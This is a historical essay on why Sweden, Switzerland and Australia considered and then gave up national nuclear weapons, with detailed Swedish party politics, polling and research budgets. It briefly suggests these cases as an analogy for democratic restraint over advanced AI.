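# Democracies that abandoned national nuclear weapons programs: Sweden, Switzerland and Australia, and what they suggest for advanced AI

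## What Sweden, Switzerland and Australia considered, and how each stopped

The governments of Sweden, Switzerland and Australia seriously considered acquiring nuclear weapons after the Second World War, but none acquired them or made a final decision to build them. Swedish work began in August 1945 and Swiss work a few months later. Australian ministers first tried to obtain nuclear weapons in 1956. All three countries later joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, as states that renounce nuclear weapons.

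Many people at the time expected more countries to build nuclear weapons. Denis Healey, later the British defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that Kennedy was relying on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. McNamara expected eight new nuclear states by 1973, including Sweden and Australia. Of the eight, only China and Israel had the bomb by then.

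### What a bomb required around 1960

To build a usable nuclear weapon, a state needed fissile material, a working design and a means of delivery, usually an aircraft. Fissile material, whose atoms split in a fast chain reaction, was the hardest of these to obtain. The two practical kinds were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, so a state has to enrich the uranium in a large, complex plant. Plutonium forms when uranium sits in a running reactor. Chemists then have to dissolve the used fuel and separate out the plutonium, a step known as reprocessing. Weapons-grade plutonium, the kind best suited to bombs, comes from uranium that has spent only a short time in the reactor.

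The type of reactor therefore mattered a lot. A heavy-water reactor runs on natural uranium, which a country may be able to mine itself, and is well suited to producing weapons-grade plutonium. A light-water reactor needs enriched uranium, which buyers in the 1960s got mainly from the United States on the condition that they not use it for weapons.

Swedish scientists preferred plutonium from the start because they thought enriching uranium was far too expensive. Swiss planners reached the opposite view in 1963, when they estimated that the uranium route would cost about a third as much as plutonium. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001), a report by the historian Thomas Jonter for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, gives the fullest account of the Swedish calculations. It describes an April 1954 briefing to the military command, which estimated that making three to five bombs a year would take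 55 kilograms of plutonium, 170 megawatts of reactor output and a first load of 100 to 160 tons of uranium. Eleven months earlier, the uranium estimate had been 10 to 40 tons. Countries without the bomb were partly guessing, and in 1950 the head of physics at the Swedish defence research institute could say only that one bomb probably held between 15 and 30 kilograms of plutonium. His colleagues sketched a separation plant in a trench about 150 metres long inside a rock cavern.

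Designing a weapon was less of an obstacle. The United States had published the basic principles in 1945, but designers still had to work out how much material would sustain a chain reaction and how to set it off at the right instant. By 1955 the Swedish institute had concluded that it could make a weapon if somebody supplied the plutonium. Swedish planners considered the Saab Lansen attack aircraft for delivery, Swiss planners considered the French Mirage, and the Australian air force considered first its Canberra bombers and later the American F-111.

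### Why small states wanted tactical weapons

In all three countries, most of the officers who argued for the bomb wanted tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against forces on or near the battlefield. None of the three planned to match the superpowers' ability to destroy cities. In 1953 the Swedish nuclear chemist Jan Rydberg argued that bombs had become lighter and that even a small number would make an invasion of Sweden much harder. An invading army has to gather at ports, beaches and crossings, where it makes a good target. Australia's air minister wanted nuclear weapons because his Canberra bombers carried so few conventional bombs that a serious attack would need many flights.

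Officers also expected everyone else to have such weapons soon. The United States was stationing them in Europe, and both it and Britain were relying on nuclear arms to save money on conventional forces. *Surprise Down Under* (Walsh 1997), which draws on newly opened Australian archives, quotes the country's senior defence committee in 1958 calling the trend towards nuclear weapons "inevitable" in the absence of disarmament agreements. The committee added that modern weapon systems were becoming so costly that many would not be worth buying without nuclear warheads. Officers feared that an Australian force without them would count for little beside its allies. On this view, a tactical bomb was the next standard item of equipment, as the jet fighter had been.

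The "tactical" weapons that Swiss planners asked for in 1964 were bombs of 60 to 100 kilotons each, at least four times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Some of the planners envisaged using nuclear weapons on Swiss soil.

### What the treaty asked for

Under the NPT, states that had already tested a nuclear weapon promise not to share weapons technology. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept safeguards, which are checks on their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the nuclear states undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline, and the treaty provides for cooperation on civilian nuclear technology.

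The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France and China stayed out, verification was poor, and the original term was 25 years. In Asterisk, Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. A member could, and still can, go a long way towards a bomb through work classed as peaceful.

A government that signs the treaty declares that it means to join, but the state is bound only after ratification, which usually needs parliament's approval. Sweden ratified 17 months after signing, Australia after about three years and Switzerland after more than seven.

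### Sweden, 1945–1972

On 17 August 1945, eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, a representative of the Swedish Supreme Commander asked the new defence research institute, FOA, for a report on the atomic bomb. FOA's first full study, in 1948, estimated that Sweden would need at least eight years to build one. The next year FOA signed an agreement with AB Atomenergi, the state-controlled company that was to develop civilian nuclear power. According to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019), the agreement meant that the civilian reactors could also serve a weapons effort if parliament ever wanted one.

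Only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed a Swedish nuclear weapon until 1954, when the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly supported acquiring one. His proposal divided the governing Social Democrats, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander delayed the decision. In July 1958 parliament approved money for "protection research", which was officially limited to defence against nuclear attack. Under the wider policy, which became known as freedom of action, Sweden would postpone the decision and keep the option technically open.

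Sweden's plans were most concrete in 1962, when a study group recommended that the country equip its forces with nuclear weapons unless there was an international ban. One hundred weapons were under discussion, and the first could be ready in 1972. In 1966 the government refused to fund the preparations that the military had requested. In 1968 parliament accepted a defence bill which held that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, and the government signed the NPT on 19 August. Sweden still lacked a reprocessing plant and enough heavy water at that point. It ratified the treaty on 9 January 1970, and by 1972 FOA had shut down its experimental plutonium work.

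### Switzerland, 1945–1988

Karl Kobelt, the minister responsible for the Swiss army, called a conference on atomic energy in Bern on 5 November 1945. Three months later, the resulting study commission received confidential guidelines, and the Swiss National Museum's *The Swiss atomic bomb* quotes their instruction to "strive to develop a Swiss bomb". The effort seems to have slowed by the mid-1950s. It revived in March 1957, when the chief of the general staff convened a secret group to look into acquiring nuclear arms.

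The public debate in Switzerland began in 1958, when opponents of nuclear weapons started collecting signatures for a popular initiative to ban them. A popular initiative is a constitutional amendment proposed by citizens, which needs a majority of both voters and cantons to pass. On 11 July the Federal Council, the Swiss government, declared that the army must have the most effective weapons, including nuclear weapons, but it ordered only more studies. That autumn a legal adviser to the foreign ministry told the Swedish ambassador that Switzerland would acquire nuclear weapons only if the three existing nuclear powers lost their monopoly. Voters rejected the ban in 1962, and in 1963 they rejected a proposal to require a referendum on acquiring nuclear weapons.

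Planning then reached its peak. *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (Stussi-Lauterburg, 1996), an official history drawn from internal files, describes a 58-page report from November 1963 on building the weapon in Switzerland and a stated need, in May 1964, for 50 aircraft bombs. The reversal began in April 1964, when the government had to ask parliament for a large extra sum for its Mirage fighters. The resulting scandal badly damaged the military's credibility. When the general staff requested 20 million francs for nuclear research, the Federal Council approved only one expert.

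Switzerland signed the NPT on 27 November 1969 and ratified it on 9 March 1977. Until 1988, a committee of officials continued to study how the country could preserve the option of building nuclear weapons, meeting 27 times in almost twenty years. Its members discussed several times how Switzerland might buy and store natural uranium, but nobody mentioned that the government already had five and a half tons of it in a powder factory at Wimmis.

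### Australia, 1956–1973

Australia first tried to buy nuclear weapons from Britain, which had tested them on Australian territory since 1952 without sharing what it learned. In September 1956 the air minister, Athol Townley, proposed that Australia acquire its own, and in November the defence committee recommended approaching the British government. Prime Minister Robert Menzies raised the subject with his British counterpart, Harold Macmillan, in January 1958, while admitting to "considerable personal doubts". In 1961 he asked Britain to promise Australia weapons on demand in return for its help with a proposed test ban. He let the request drop that September, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing in the atmosphere and a ban looked unlikely.

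After China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and as Britain began to withdraw its forces from Asia, Australian officials studied what Australia would need to make its own nuclear weapon. Their hopes were highest in 1969 under Prime Minister John Gorton, whose government planned a 500-megawatt power reactor at Jervis Bay. Bidders had to offer either a reactor that ran on natural uranium or one that came with an enrichment plant, so that Australia would not depend on foreign fuel.

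Gorton opened his election campaign that October by opposing the NPT. Four months later he announced that Australia would sign, but said this did not mean it had decided to ratify. Walsh suggests that Australia may have signed early to keep the nuclear option, because states that signed before the treaty came into force were not bound until they ratified, while later signatories were bound at once. A long contest between ministries lay behind these shifts. The Labor Party, which had favoured ratification for years, won the election of 1972, ratified the treaty in 1973 and cancelled the reactor.

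### Ambition, hedge and programme

Writers on these cases use "nuclear weapons programme" loosely, and the phrase can suggest production where a country had only carried out studies. It helps to distinguish an ambition, nuclear hedging and a programme. A country has an ambition when people in office want the weapon and look for ways to get it, whatever their means. Nuclear hedging is keeping the ability to build the weapon fairly quickly without deciding to build it. Jonter defines a programme using a strict test from the political scientist Stephen Meyer, which requires the state to have started work with the goal of producing at least one device a year, on average, for several years.

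By that test none of the three had a programme. Sweden came closest. At its peak it was seriously hedging, with weapon-design studies under way and reactors chosen partly for their plutonium. It is less clear how close it came. Jonter argues that Sweden reached "latent capability", the ability to start a programme, as early as 1955. Yet in 1965 the military still expected five and a half years to pass between a decision and production, close to the maximum of six years that Meyer gives for a country starting with no nuclear industry. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, estimates that Sweden was "a few years" away in 1968. Sweden therefore had the knowledge to build weapons but much less of the industrial plant needed.

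In 1964 Switzerland had an ambition that its government openly backed. Its hedge came later and was small. The Swiss National Museum describes the work that continued until 1988 as a secret weapons programme, but the budget for 1970 to 1972 was about 68,000 francs, including part-time scientists. Australia's bids of 1958 and 1961 were also ambitions, but they needed no nuclear industry because another country would have made the bombs. In 1969 Gorton's government was trying to build a hedge, but it had two research reactors and never got the third it wanted.

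### Stopped at home, or stopped from outside?

A veto point is a place in a political system where a policy that needs approval can be stopped, such as the Swedish parliament's vote on the research budget or an Australian cabinet meeting. A security guarantee is an ally's promise, formal or merely expected, to defend a state. If the promise extends to nuclear weapons, it is called a nuclear umbrella. Australia had a defence treaty with the United States from 1951. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral and had no such treaty, although some Swedish officers came to believe that the American umbrella covered them anyway.

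Each country's domestic refusal can be dated, Switzerland's to a cabinet decision in 1964, Sweden's to the 1966 budget, and Australia's to the 1972 election. Each country also faced foreign pressure in the same years, and historians weigh the two influences differently. The Swiss National Museum writes that the superpowers obliged Switzerland to sign the NPT. Jonter gives American policy a large share in the Swedish outcome but finds that outcome hard to imagine without Erlander's handling of his party. Walsh observes that Australia tried hardest to buy the bomb when it was safest and gave up the option as its surroundings grew more dangerous, a pattern that is hard to explain by security alone.

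The dates do not show whether domestic politics stopped these projects or only formally confirmed an outcome that other forces had produced, because a government's refusal can come after the real decision. Swedish engineers had stopped planning civilian reactors around military needs by 1965, a year before the government turned down the military's request, so the refusal may have ended a project that was already in serious trouble.

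Robichaud, in Asterisk, takes the limited spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors, need not spread or develop unchecked either. If parliaments, parties and cabinets ended the three nuclear programs, a democracy might restrain its own pursuit of advanced AI by similar means. If allies and fuel suppliers ended them, a country that leads in AI and depends on no other country has much less to learn from these cases.

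## How the Swedish Social Democrats split over the bomb

In 1952 the head of the Swedish air force, Bengt Nordenskiöld, became the first senior officer to say publicly that Sweden should acquire nuclear weapons. Jonter dates the debate from his statement, but it became serious only in 1954, when the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, published his plan for the armed forces, known as ÖB-54. Swedlund wanted the weapons mainly for use against an invading force, though he thought they might also deter one. He argued that they would help Sweden defend its non-alignment, the policy of staying out of alliances in peacetime so as to stay neutral in war.

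Once the supreme commander had publicly asked for the bomb, the parties had to take sides. According to Jonter, in 1955 the Conservatives wanted the weapon, the Liberals leaned towards it without committing themselves, and the Centre Party, which represented farmers, was undecided. The Social Democrats, who had led almost every government since 1932, had senior members on both sides. Erlander would have preferred to avoid an open debate. He hoped to agree a position within his own party and then negotiate with the Liberals and Conservatives, but the Conservatives began to press harder before he had a position to offer.

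### The factions and their arguments

Erlander himself favoured the weapon well into the 1950s. The case for it followed from his party's defence policy. Social Democratic governments had paid for large armed forces since the war because a neutral country had to be able to defend itself alone. Most officers expected invaders to carry tactical nuclear weapons, and a Swedish army without them might no longer be able to defend the country against such an attack.

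*Har svenskarna slutat ängslas och lärt sig älska bomben?* (Cassel, Rönnerstrand and colleagues, 2026) identifies the leaders of the labour movement's opposition to the bomb as the party's women's federation, the foreign minister Östen Undén, and a circle of left-wing writers around the novelist Per-Anders Fogelström.

Undén had been foreign minister since 1945 and put much of his effort into international disarmament. A Swedish bomb would have undercut that work, since Sweden could hardly ask the nuclear powers to stop testing while it prepared to join them. It might also have encouraged other countries to build their own. Erlander made both arguments in early 1956, when he told his party that a decision to build would complicate the talks between the United States and the Soviet Union and probably lead to more nuclear states.

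The bomb also faced a military objection that did not depend on hopes for disarmament. Cole (1996) recounts in *Atomic Bombast*, a study of Swedish decision-making, that the Soviet government warned Sweden that no nuclear deterrent could be "neutral". Swedish leaders came to think that a small arsenal would make their country a more likely target in a war between the two blocs, although supporters of the weapon had argued that it would keep Sweden out of such a war.

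The party's women's federation went furthest in opposing the bomb. Inga Thorsson had chaired it since 1952, when she was 37. Until then, her main interests had been childcare and the conditions of unmarried mothers. She belonged to the party's pacifist wing, which opposed any expansion of the armed forces. According to the Swedish women's biographical dictionary, Svenskt kvinnobiografiskt lexikon, she learned of the military's plans from Ulla Lindström, the only woman in Erlander's government, and decided to use the federation as her platform. The federation grew to more than 70,000 members under her leadership.

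The government held its first meeting on nuclear weapons in November 1955, and the party board took up the subject in February 1956. Erlander had spoken to the leading figures on each side beforehand and proposed postponing the decision. During a heated discussion, Thorsson declared that her federation would publicly oppose a Swedish bomb whatever the board decided. The board accepted the postponement, but Thorsson and Lindström left the meeting in protest.

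Her declaration broke an unwritten rule. The party leadership expected the federation to take no formal position until the party had announced its own, and several members accused it of disloyalty. Had the federation waited, the board could have argued in private and then asked everyone to defend the result. Instead, Erlander knew that a decision to build the weapon would meet organised resistance within his own party, carried by local branches. The women's federation had no constitutional power over defence policy, but it had helped make the party board a place where the weapon could be blocked.

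### Why a split threatened Erlander's government

Erlander needed the support of nearly all of his own party's members of parliament. The table shows each party's position and the seats it won in the second chamber, the directly elected house of the Swedish parliament.

| Party | View of the weapon in 1955 | Seats, 1956 | Seats, 1958 | Seats, 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | Divided | 106 | 111 | 114 |
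| Liberals | Leaning in favour | 58 | 38 | 40 |
| Conservatives | In favour | 42 | 45 | 39 |
| Centre Party | No position | 19 | 32 | 34 |
| Communists | Against | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 231 | 231 | 232 |

After the 1956 election Erlander governed in coalition with the Centre Party, and together they had 125 of the 231 seats. The coalition broke up in October 1957 over his plan for a compulsory supplementary pension. He then led a minority government, lost the pension vote in the second chamber and called an early election for June 1958. The Social Democrats and Communists together won 116 seats, and the other parties won 115. The pension bill passed in May 1959 by 115 votes to 114. The Speaker, a Social Democrat, could not vote, and the government won only because one Liberal abstained.

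Erlander might well have won a vote to build the bomb. The Conservatives and probably many Liberals would have supported him, and their votes could have made up for a large Social Democratic rebellion. But he would have passed the most divisive measure of the decade with the votes of the parties that were trying to defeat his pension reform. If even a handful of angry Social Democrats had then left the party or stayed away from other votes, he would have lost his majority in the second chamber on everything else.

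Erlander did have some protection. The Social Democrats held a majority in the first chamber, which local councils elected, and when the chambers disagreed about spending, parliament added their votes together. That was little help with the pension law, which both chambers had to approve, and it would not have helped at the polls. Erlander needed the women's federation to canvass in the 1956 national election, the 1957 pension referendum, two elections in 1958 (one of them local) and the 1960 national election.

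Renouncing the bomb was also politically risky for Erlander in the late 1950s. The Conservatives would have accused his government of leaving the country undefended, and Social Democrats who supported the weapon would have rebelled. The split therefore discouraged a firm decision either way.

### The campaign outside parliament

Erlander chose not to campaign for either side, which left opponents of the bomb in his party free to campaign openly. Thorsson organised local meetings and entered parliament in 1957. Trade unions, churches, temperance societies and peace groups joined the opposition.

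Twenty-one well-known authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition against a Swedish bomb in 1958. It became the basis of the Action Group against a Swedish Atomic Bomb, known by its Swedish initials, AMSA. AMSA sent academics and cultural figures to speak at meetings and debates around the country. It recruited from several parties but barred communists from speaking for it or holding prominent positions.

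By banning communists from its platforms, AMSA made it harder for critics to dismiss the churchmen and professors who appeared on them. Swedish officers expected to fight the Soviet Union, so opponents could easily present a campaign against the weapon as a service to Moscow. The conservative journal Svensk Tidskrift did much the same in its 1959 article *Varför atomvapen?* ("Why atomic weapons?"), which said that the communists had been delighted to receive help from parts of the Social Democratic women's movement.

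The same article is useful evidence of the campaign's effect, because its author wanted the bomb and had no reason to flatter the people who opposed it. The author called the opposition loud rather than strong and complained that the government was keeping quiet and stalling, but then remarked that one could understand Mr Erlander, given the movement that had grown up. So at least one opponent of the campaign thought it explained the delay.

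Swedish newspapers and magazines published nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959. That count measures attention and does not show which way the articles leaned. Herbert Tingsten, the editor of Dagens Nyheter, the country's leading liberal daily, argued for the bomb in its pages. He claimed that a majority supported it in every group of the population "apart from women".

Thorsson's position in national politics weakened during these years. In 1958 she was offered the post of Stockholm's city commissioner for social welfare, which she at first refused. Erlander persuaded her to accept by arguing that no woman had been offered such a post before, and she gave up her seat in parliament. In 1962 the government made her ambassador in Tel Aviv. Lindström wrote in her diary that the party was exporting the most competent chair its largest affiliated organisation had ever had.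 There is no recorded evidence that Erlander wanted Thorsson out of the way because of the bomb, and she remained chair of the federation until 1964.

### What the polls recorded

Jonter reports that in a 1957 national poll, 40 per cent of Swedes supported acquiring nuclear weapons, 36 per cent opposed it and 24 per cent were unsure. In a 1965 national poll, support had fallen to 17 per cent and opposition had risen to 69 per cent, with 14 per cent unsure. He doesn't say who conducted the polls or what question they used. The 1957 figures may come from a survey described in Särlvik and Westerståhl's *Referendum study 1957*, in which interviewers asked 1,037 voters about pensions and the atomic bomb, but this is a guess.

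The exact wording of the question does survive for a series of local surveys. A government board for psychological defence, which prepared the country to resist enemy propaganda, interviewed residents of the southern city of Malmö five times between 1957 and 1960. Melén (1961) published the results in *Rapport över Beredskapsnämndens undersökningar av "försvarsviljan" i Malmö och Holmsund*. The interviewers first noted that radio, television and the press had discussed whether Sweden should acquire atomic weapons, and then asked: "Do you think we should do so or that we should not?" The percentages in favour were as follows.

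| Group in Malmö | Oct 1957 | Oct 1958 | Mar 1959 | Oct 1959 | Mar 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 42 | 57 | 61 | 42 |
| Men | 47 | 48 | 59 | 63 | 40 |
| Women | 34 | 36 | 55 | 59 | 43 |
| Conservative supporters | 60 | 63 | 80 | 85 | 63 |
| Liberal supporters | 44 | 49 | 66 | 70 | 37 |
| Social Democratic supporters | 32 | 30 | 42 | 42 | 33 |

These figures suggest that the campaign did not steadily reduce support for the bomb. AMSA began work in 1958, and a year later a clear majority in Malmö wanted the weapon. Support among women rose by 23 points between October 1958 and October 1959, even though the women's federation had led the opposition. By then, Tingsten's exception for women no longer held in Malmö. When support collapsed, it fell most among Liberals, from 70 per cent to 37 per cent in five months.

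The board questioned the same people in the first three rounds and a second group in the last two, so both the rise of early 1959 and the fall of the following winter occurred among people it had already questioned. Melén stresses that the Malmö results may not hold for the rest of Sweden, and adds that people in Malmö customarily favoured defence. In the northern town of Holmsund, where pacifism had deep roots, only 18 per cent wanted the weapon in February 1960. Melén also warns that people's opinions on defence shifted more easily than their general political views, and that in 1957 Malmö residents had only a very vague idea of what the question was about.

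The row for Social Democratic supporters is probably the most important for Erlander's position. No more than 42 per cent of them wanted the bomb, even at the peak in October 1959 and in a city that favoured defence. Conservative supporters were twice as likely to want it, so building it would have appealed far more to Erlander's opponents' voters than to his own.

### Undén, Myrdal and disarmament

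While the parties argued, the foreign ministry was building Sweden's reputation as an advocate of disarmament. Sweden took a seat on the United Nations Security Council in January 1957 and proposed a pause in nuclear testing the same month. Undén continued to press for a test ban in the General Assembly. In 1961 he proposed what became known as the Undén Plan, under which states without nuclear weapons would form a club and agree to remain without them. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2012) notes that the plan failed to win consensus because Sweden's Western friends did not support it. At the same session, the assembly did reach consensus on an Irish resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons.

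Undén appointed the sociologist and diplomat Alva Myrdal to develop a disarmament programme. From March 1962 she led Sweden's work in a new eighteen-nation negotiating committee in Geneva, where Sweden was one of eight neutral members. Swedish negotiators later helped draft the NPT and pushed for it to commit the nuclear powers to disarm. Myrdal received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982.

Throughout this time, FOA kept studying how to design a weapon. Jonter and Rosengren call this a double-track policy, in which Sweden worked for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons but kept its option to build them in case the treaty failed. A government can follow both tracks for a while, but the diplomatic one gradually becomes harder to abandon. By the mid-1960s, a decision to build would have meant publicly repudiating what Swedish ministers had told the United Nations for almost a decade.

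### Erlander changes his mind

Erlander was unusually well prepared for a prime minister to judge the technical side. He had studied physics at university before taking a degree in other subjects. During the war he discussed the latest nuclear research with an old college friend, Torsten Gustafson, by then a professor of physics at Lund, who later became his personal adviser on nuclear matters. Erlander also read scientific papers and talked to the Nobel laureates Niels Bohr and Patrick Blackett.

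By his own account, Erlander's doubts began in 1957, the year after the confrontation on the party board. He wrote in his memoirs that he "needed considerable years of reading, discussing and thinking" before he reached a position that satisfied him. The diary evidence Jonter cites shows a more political worry about how to deal with a conflict that seemed capable of splitting his party. In 1961 he told Undén that he now believed nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable and reduce national and international security.

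Erlander did not announce this conclusion, or even share it widely among his party's leaders, so the change is hard to date precisely. His memoirs appeared in 1976, after he had retired and Sweden had joined the NPT and become known for disarmament. By then he had good reason to remember a long period of reflection rather than party management. The conversation with Undén is better evidence because it took place while the question was still open. But Undén was the weapon's leading opponent in the cabinet, and Erlander may have told him what he wanted to hear.

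### Whether the campaign moved the leaders

Thorsson clearly intervened before any turn in public opinion. She announced her federation's opposition in February 1956, two years before AMSA existed and at least a year before a national poll found slightly more Swedes for the bomb than against it. When Erlander avoided a decision in 1956, he faced an organised minority in his own party that was prepared to defy its leadership, not a hostile electorate. A leader was partly responsible for even this opposition, since Thorsson had acted on information from a cabinet minister.

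It is much less certain that the wider campaign changed Erlander's own view of the weapon. His doubts began before AMSA's petition, and the reason he gave Undén in 1961 was about security. Public opinion would also have been hard to follow, since the figures in the Malmö surveys rose by almost 20 points and fell back within eighteen months. The campaign may have mattered more by making acquisition politically harder for a prime minister who was already losing interest in it.

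Cole puts more weight on the leaders' influence on the public. On his account, Swedish leaders praised disarmament and neutrality for so long that they helped make the public hostile to nuclear weapons, and then did not dare to face the political consequences of acquiring them. Jonter, too, writes that Undén greatly influenced opinion. The order of events fits this account, since Undén was arguing for a test ban at the United Nations from 1957, and the large national majority against the bomb appears only in the 1965 poll.

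The Malmö figures are some evidence for Cole's view, but they also suggest other causes. Support fell between October 1959 and March 1960, just after Liberal and Social Democratic committees had published long-awaited reports on the weapon, so voters may have been following their parties. The Cold War also seemed to be easing in those months. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had visited the United States in September, and the great powers had agreed to a summit in Paris. Melén thought domestic debate and foreign events had probably both affected attitudes to defence, perhaps foreign events most of all. Surveys taken months apart cannot separate the two effects. After 1960 there were other influences, including a leaflet signed by Erlander and the king that the government sent to every citizen in 1961, describing the light, heat and blast of a nuclear attack.

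Public opposition has also outlasted the diplomacy that may have encouraged it. *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025) finds that Swedish disarmament initiatives became more cautious and irregular after the Cold War. Yet in a 2025 national survey of 1,776 people, 67 per cent called the proposal that "Sweden should acquire its own nuclear weapons" a bad idea and 13 per cent a good one, close to the 1965 result. Cassel and colleagues found that people's answers had more to do with their party, ideology and trust in others than with how much they worried about war, though all the factors they tested together explained only 12 per cent of the variation. If Swedes in the 1960s formed their views in a similar way, party leaders' positions would have mattered a good deal, but a survey taken sixty years later cannot establish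 that.

By the mid-1960s, Erlander, most of his party and most voters opposed the bomb. Swedlund's successor, Torsten Rapp, kept requesting money for nuclear weapons research. According to the National Security Archive's *Will Sweden Go Nuclear?* (2016), which draws on declassified American intelligence reports, Erlander had already decided privately against the weapon but still tried to postpone the decision each time Rapp asked.

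## How postponing the decision turned into giving the weapon up

Erlander's long postponement began in February 1956, when the party board agreed to wait until 1958. According to Jonter, the delay would let opponents keep organising and working for disarmament while supporters carried on with technical preparations. In 1958 the government found reasons to wait again, and it continued to do so until there was little left to decide.

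### 1956: a delay that cost supporters little

Besides citing the disarmament talks, Erlander told the board that the government should wait because it did not yet know enough about what making a nuclear weapon would involve. Supporters of the weapon could accept this reason because it called for more research. Three months earlier, FOA had estimated that the first weapons would take eight to ten years, so a two-year wait for the formal decision did not seem serious as long as preparations continued.

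Sweden was also getting free, useful information from abroad. Until the summer of 1955, FOA expected each bomb to need at least 10 kilograms of plutonium. It cut its estimate to 6 kilograms after scientists released new calculations at a conference in Geneva. In 1958 FOA asked for permission to run its own experiments on how much material would sustain a chain reaction, but a second Geneva conference provided the answers first. During these years, Sweden could move closer to a bomb without its government deciding whether to build one.

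Postponing the decision gave opponents time and may also have spared them a defeat, because Erlander might well have won a vote to build the weapon.

### 1958: two programmes and one vote

In May 1957 the supreme commander gave FOA three months to produce a new study, because he expected a political decision soon. By July 1958 FOA had two research plans ready, the device programme in case parliament chose to acquire nuclear weapons and the protection programme in case it did not. Jonter's archival report gives the figures for both.

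The device programme needed 395 people and about 120 million kronor between 1959 and 1965. If parliament approved it by July 1959, FOA expected to have 10 kilograms of plutonium in 1965 and a prototype weapon in 1966. The protection programme needed 283 people and about 100 million kronor. Its stated purpose was to learn how an attacker's weapons worked, so that Sweden could plan its tactics, equipment and shelters. It also included work with plutonium that was not weapons grade.

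The government recommended the protection programme, and parliament approved it that month. The Liberals and the Centre Party agreed that a decision on the weapon itself would be premature. The Conservatives said they wanted tactical nuclear weapons but did not press for a final decision.

Supporters of the bomb had lost the vote but kept most of the research money, since the protection programme cost five-sixths as much as the device programme. They could also believe that Sweden had lost little time. The cost comparison somewhat overstates how well they did, because both plans covered only research. Production would have cost far more. In 1955 FOA had estimated that making three plutonium bombs a year would require an investment of 250 million kronor.

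Opponents gained a more favorable default. The government wrote in its bill that research aimed directly at designing nuclear weapons would not take place without a decision by parliament. From then on, supporters needed parliament to approve a change, while opponents only needed the existing policy to continue for another year. This was an advantage in a divided party because Erlander could give opponents what they wanted without asking anyone to vote against the bomb.

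### 1959: the party committee

In December 1958 Erlander announced a Social Democratic committee on the question. He chaired it and appointed members from both sides. A year later the committee reported that Sweden could wait until at least the mid-1960s to decide, by which time international developments should have shown whether the country could be safe without nuclear weapons.

The committee also tried to settle what FOA could do in the meantime. Its members admitted that nobody could draw a clear line between studying protection and studying design, since both required understanding how a weapon worked. They recommended broader research under government guidelines, with doubtful cases going to the government, but no research aimed directly at manufacture. They wrote that the government need not decide before 1963 whether to cross that limit, and that it would keep "full freedom of action"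 until then.

Supporters got wider research and their party's agreement that Sweden might still need the weapon. Opponents got at least three more years before a decision and their party's endorsement of the limit. The committee had also made the decision depend on international developments, which opponents could influence, and Undén was already working at the United Nations to change them.

Timing also mattered, because support for the bomb in the Malmö surveys peaked two months before the committee reported. If Erlander had promised voters a final answer that year, he would have had to give it when the pressure to say yes was near its highest.

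### 1960–1965: the option falls behind

Keeping the option open was harder than parliament had assumed. For the budget year 1960–61, FOA asked for an extra 5.6 million kronor to prepare the basis for a weapon design. The defence minister, Sven Andersson, refused, saying it would conflict with the 1958 decision. The government's instructions to FOA then prohibited research to produce the technical and economic information needed for manufacture.

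Two years later the government dropped that prohibition from its instructions without going back to parliament. Nobody has found a record of the reason. Jonter thinks ministers saw that a country could not keep a real option while forbidding the studies needed for a decision, but feared that parliament would refuse permission. By then FOA had already exceeded the limits a few times.

Looser rules did not bring a weapon much closer. The table shows how long planners expected Sweden to need at different dates.

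| Year of estimate | Expected wait for a first weapon |
|---|---|
| 1948 | At least 8 years |
| 1955 | 8 to 10 years |
| 1958 | 8 years, with a prototype in 1966 |
| 1962 | 10 years, with a first weapon in 1972 |
| 1963 | 7 years from a decision |
| 1965 | 5½ years from a decision |

After seventeen years of research, the estimated wait had shortened by only about a third. The estimates rest on different assumptions, so small changes between them mean little. In 1962, for example, planners expected to use a civilian reactor, whereas in 1965 they assumed that Sweden would build one specially for plutonium. But the long delay recorded in 1962 arose because the weapons plan depended on the civilian nuclear programme, which was late.

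The study group that made the 1962 estimate proposed what it called gradual acquisition. The government would put off the final decision until Sweden could add nuclear weapons to its forces fairly quickly, and meanwhile take every step needed to make that possible. This form of postponement would be expensive, because Sweden would have to obtain heavy water that no foreign supplier could inspect and build a reprocessing plant that its civilian programme would not need before 1975. The group also wanted the government to lift the limits on research one by one.

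### 1965–1968: the government declines to pay

By 1965 the officers were no longer asking for nuclear weapons. They left them out of that year's defence proposal and, with the supreme commander's approval, accepted that freedom of action should continue. But they wanted money to make that freedom usable. In March the chiefs of staff complained that the policy was too vague for rational planning. They proposed project planning, design work and a stock of heavy water, so that Sweden could produce a weapon sooner if it decided to. In May, senior commanders put the cost of construction work and raw materials at 50 million kronor.

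That autumn the chief of the defence staff asked FOA for matching research plans. He added that if the government and parliament said no, they might also have to consider cutting the research budget. FOA applied for 6 million kronor. The government granted 3 million for other purposes, such as long-term defence planning, and parliament approved this in 1966.

Jonter regards that budget as the practical end of the Swedish plans, because without the preparations Sweden could no longer produce a weapon at a reasonable cost or in a reasonable time. Formally, the government had only turned down a research grant. Supporters kept the protection research and, on paper, the option to build a weapon, but opponents had stopped the work needed to use it.

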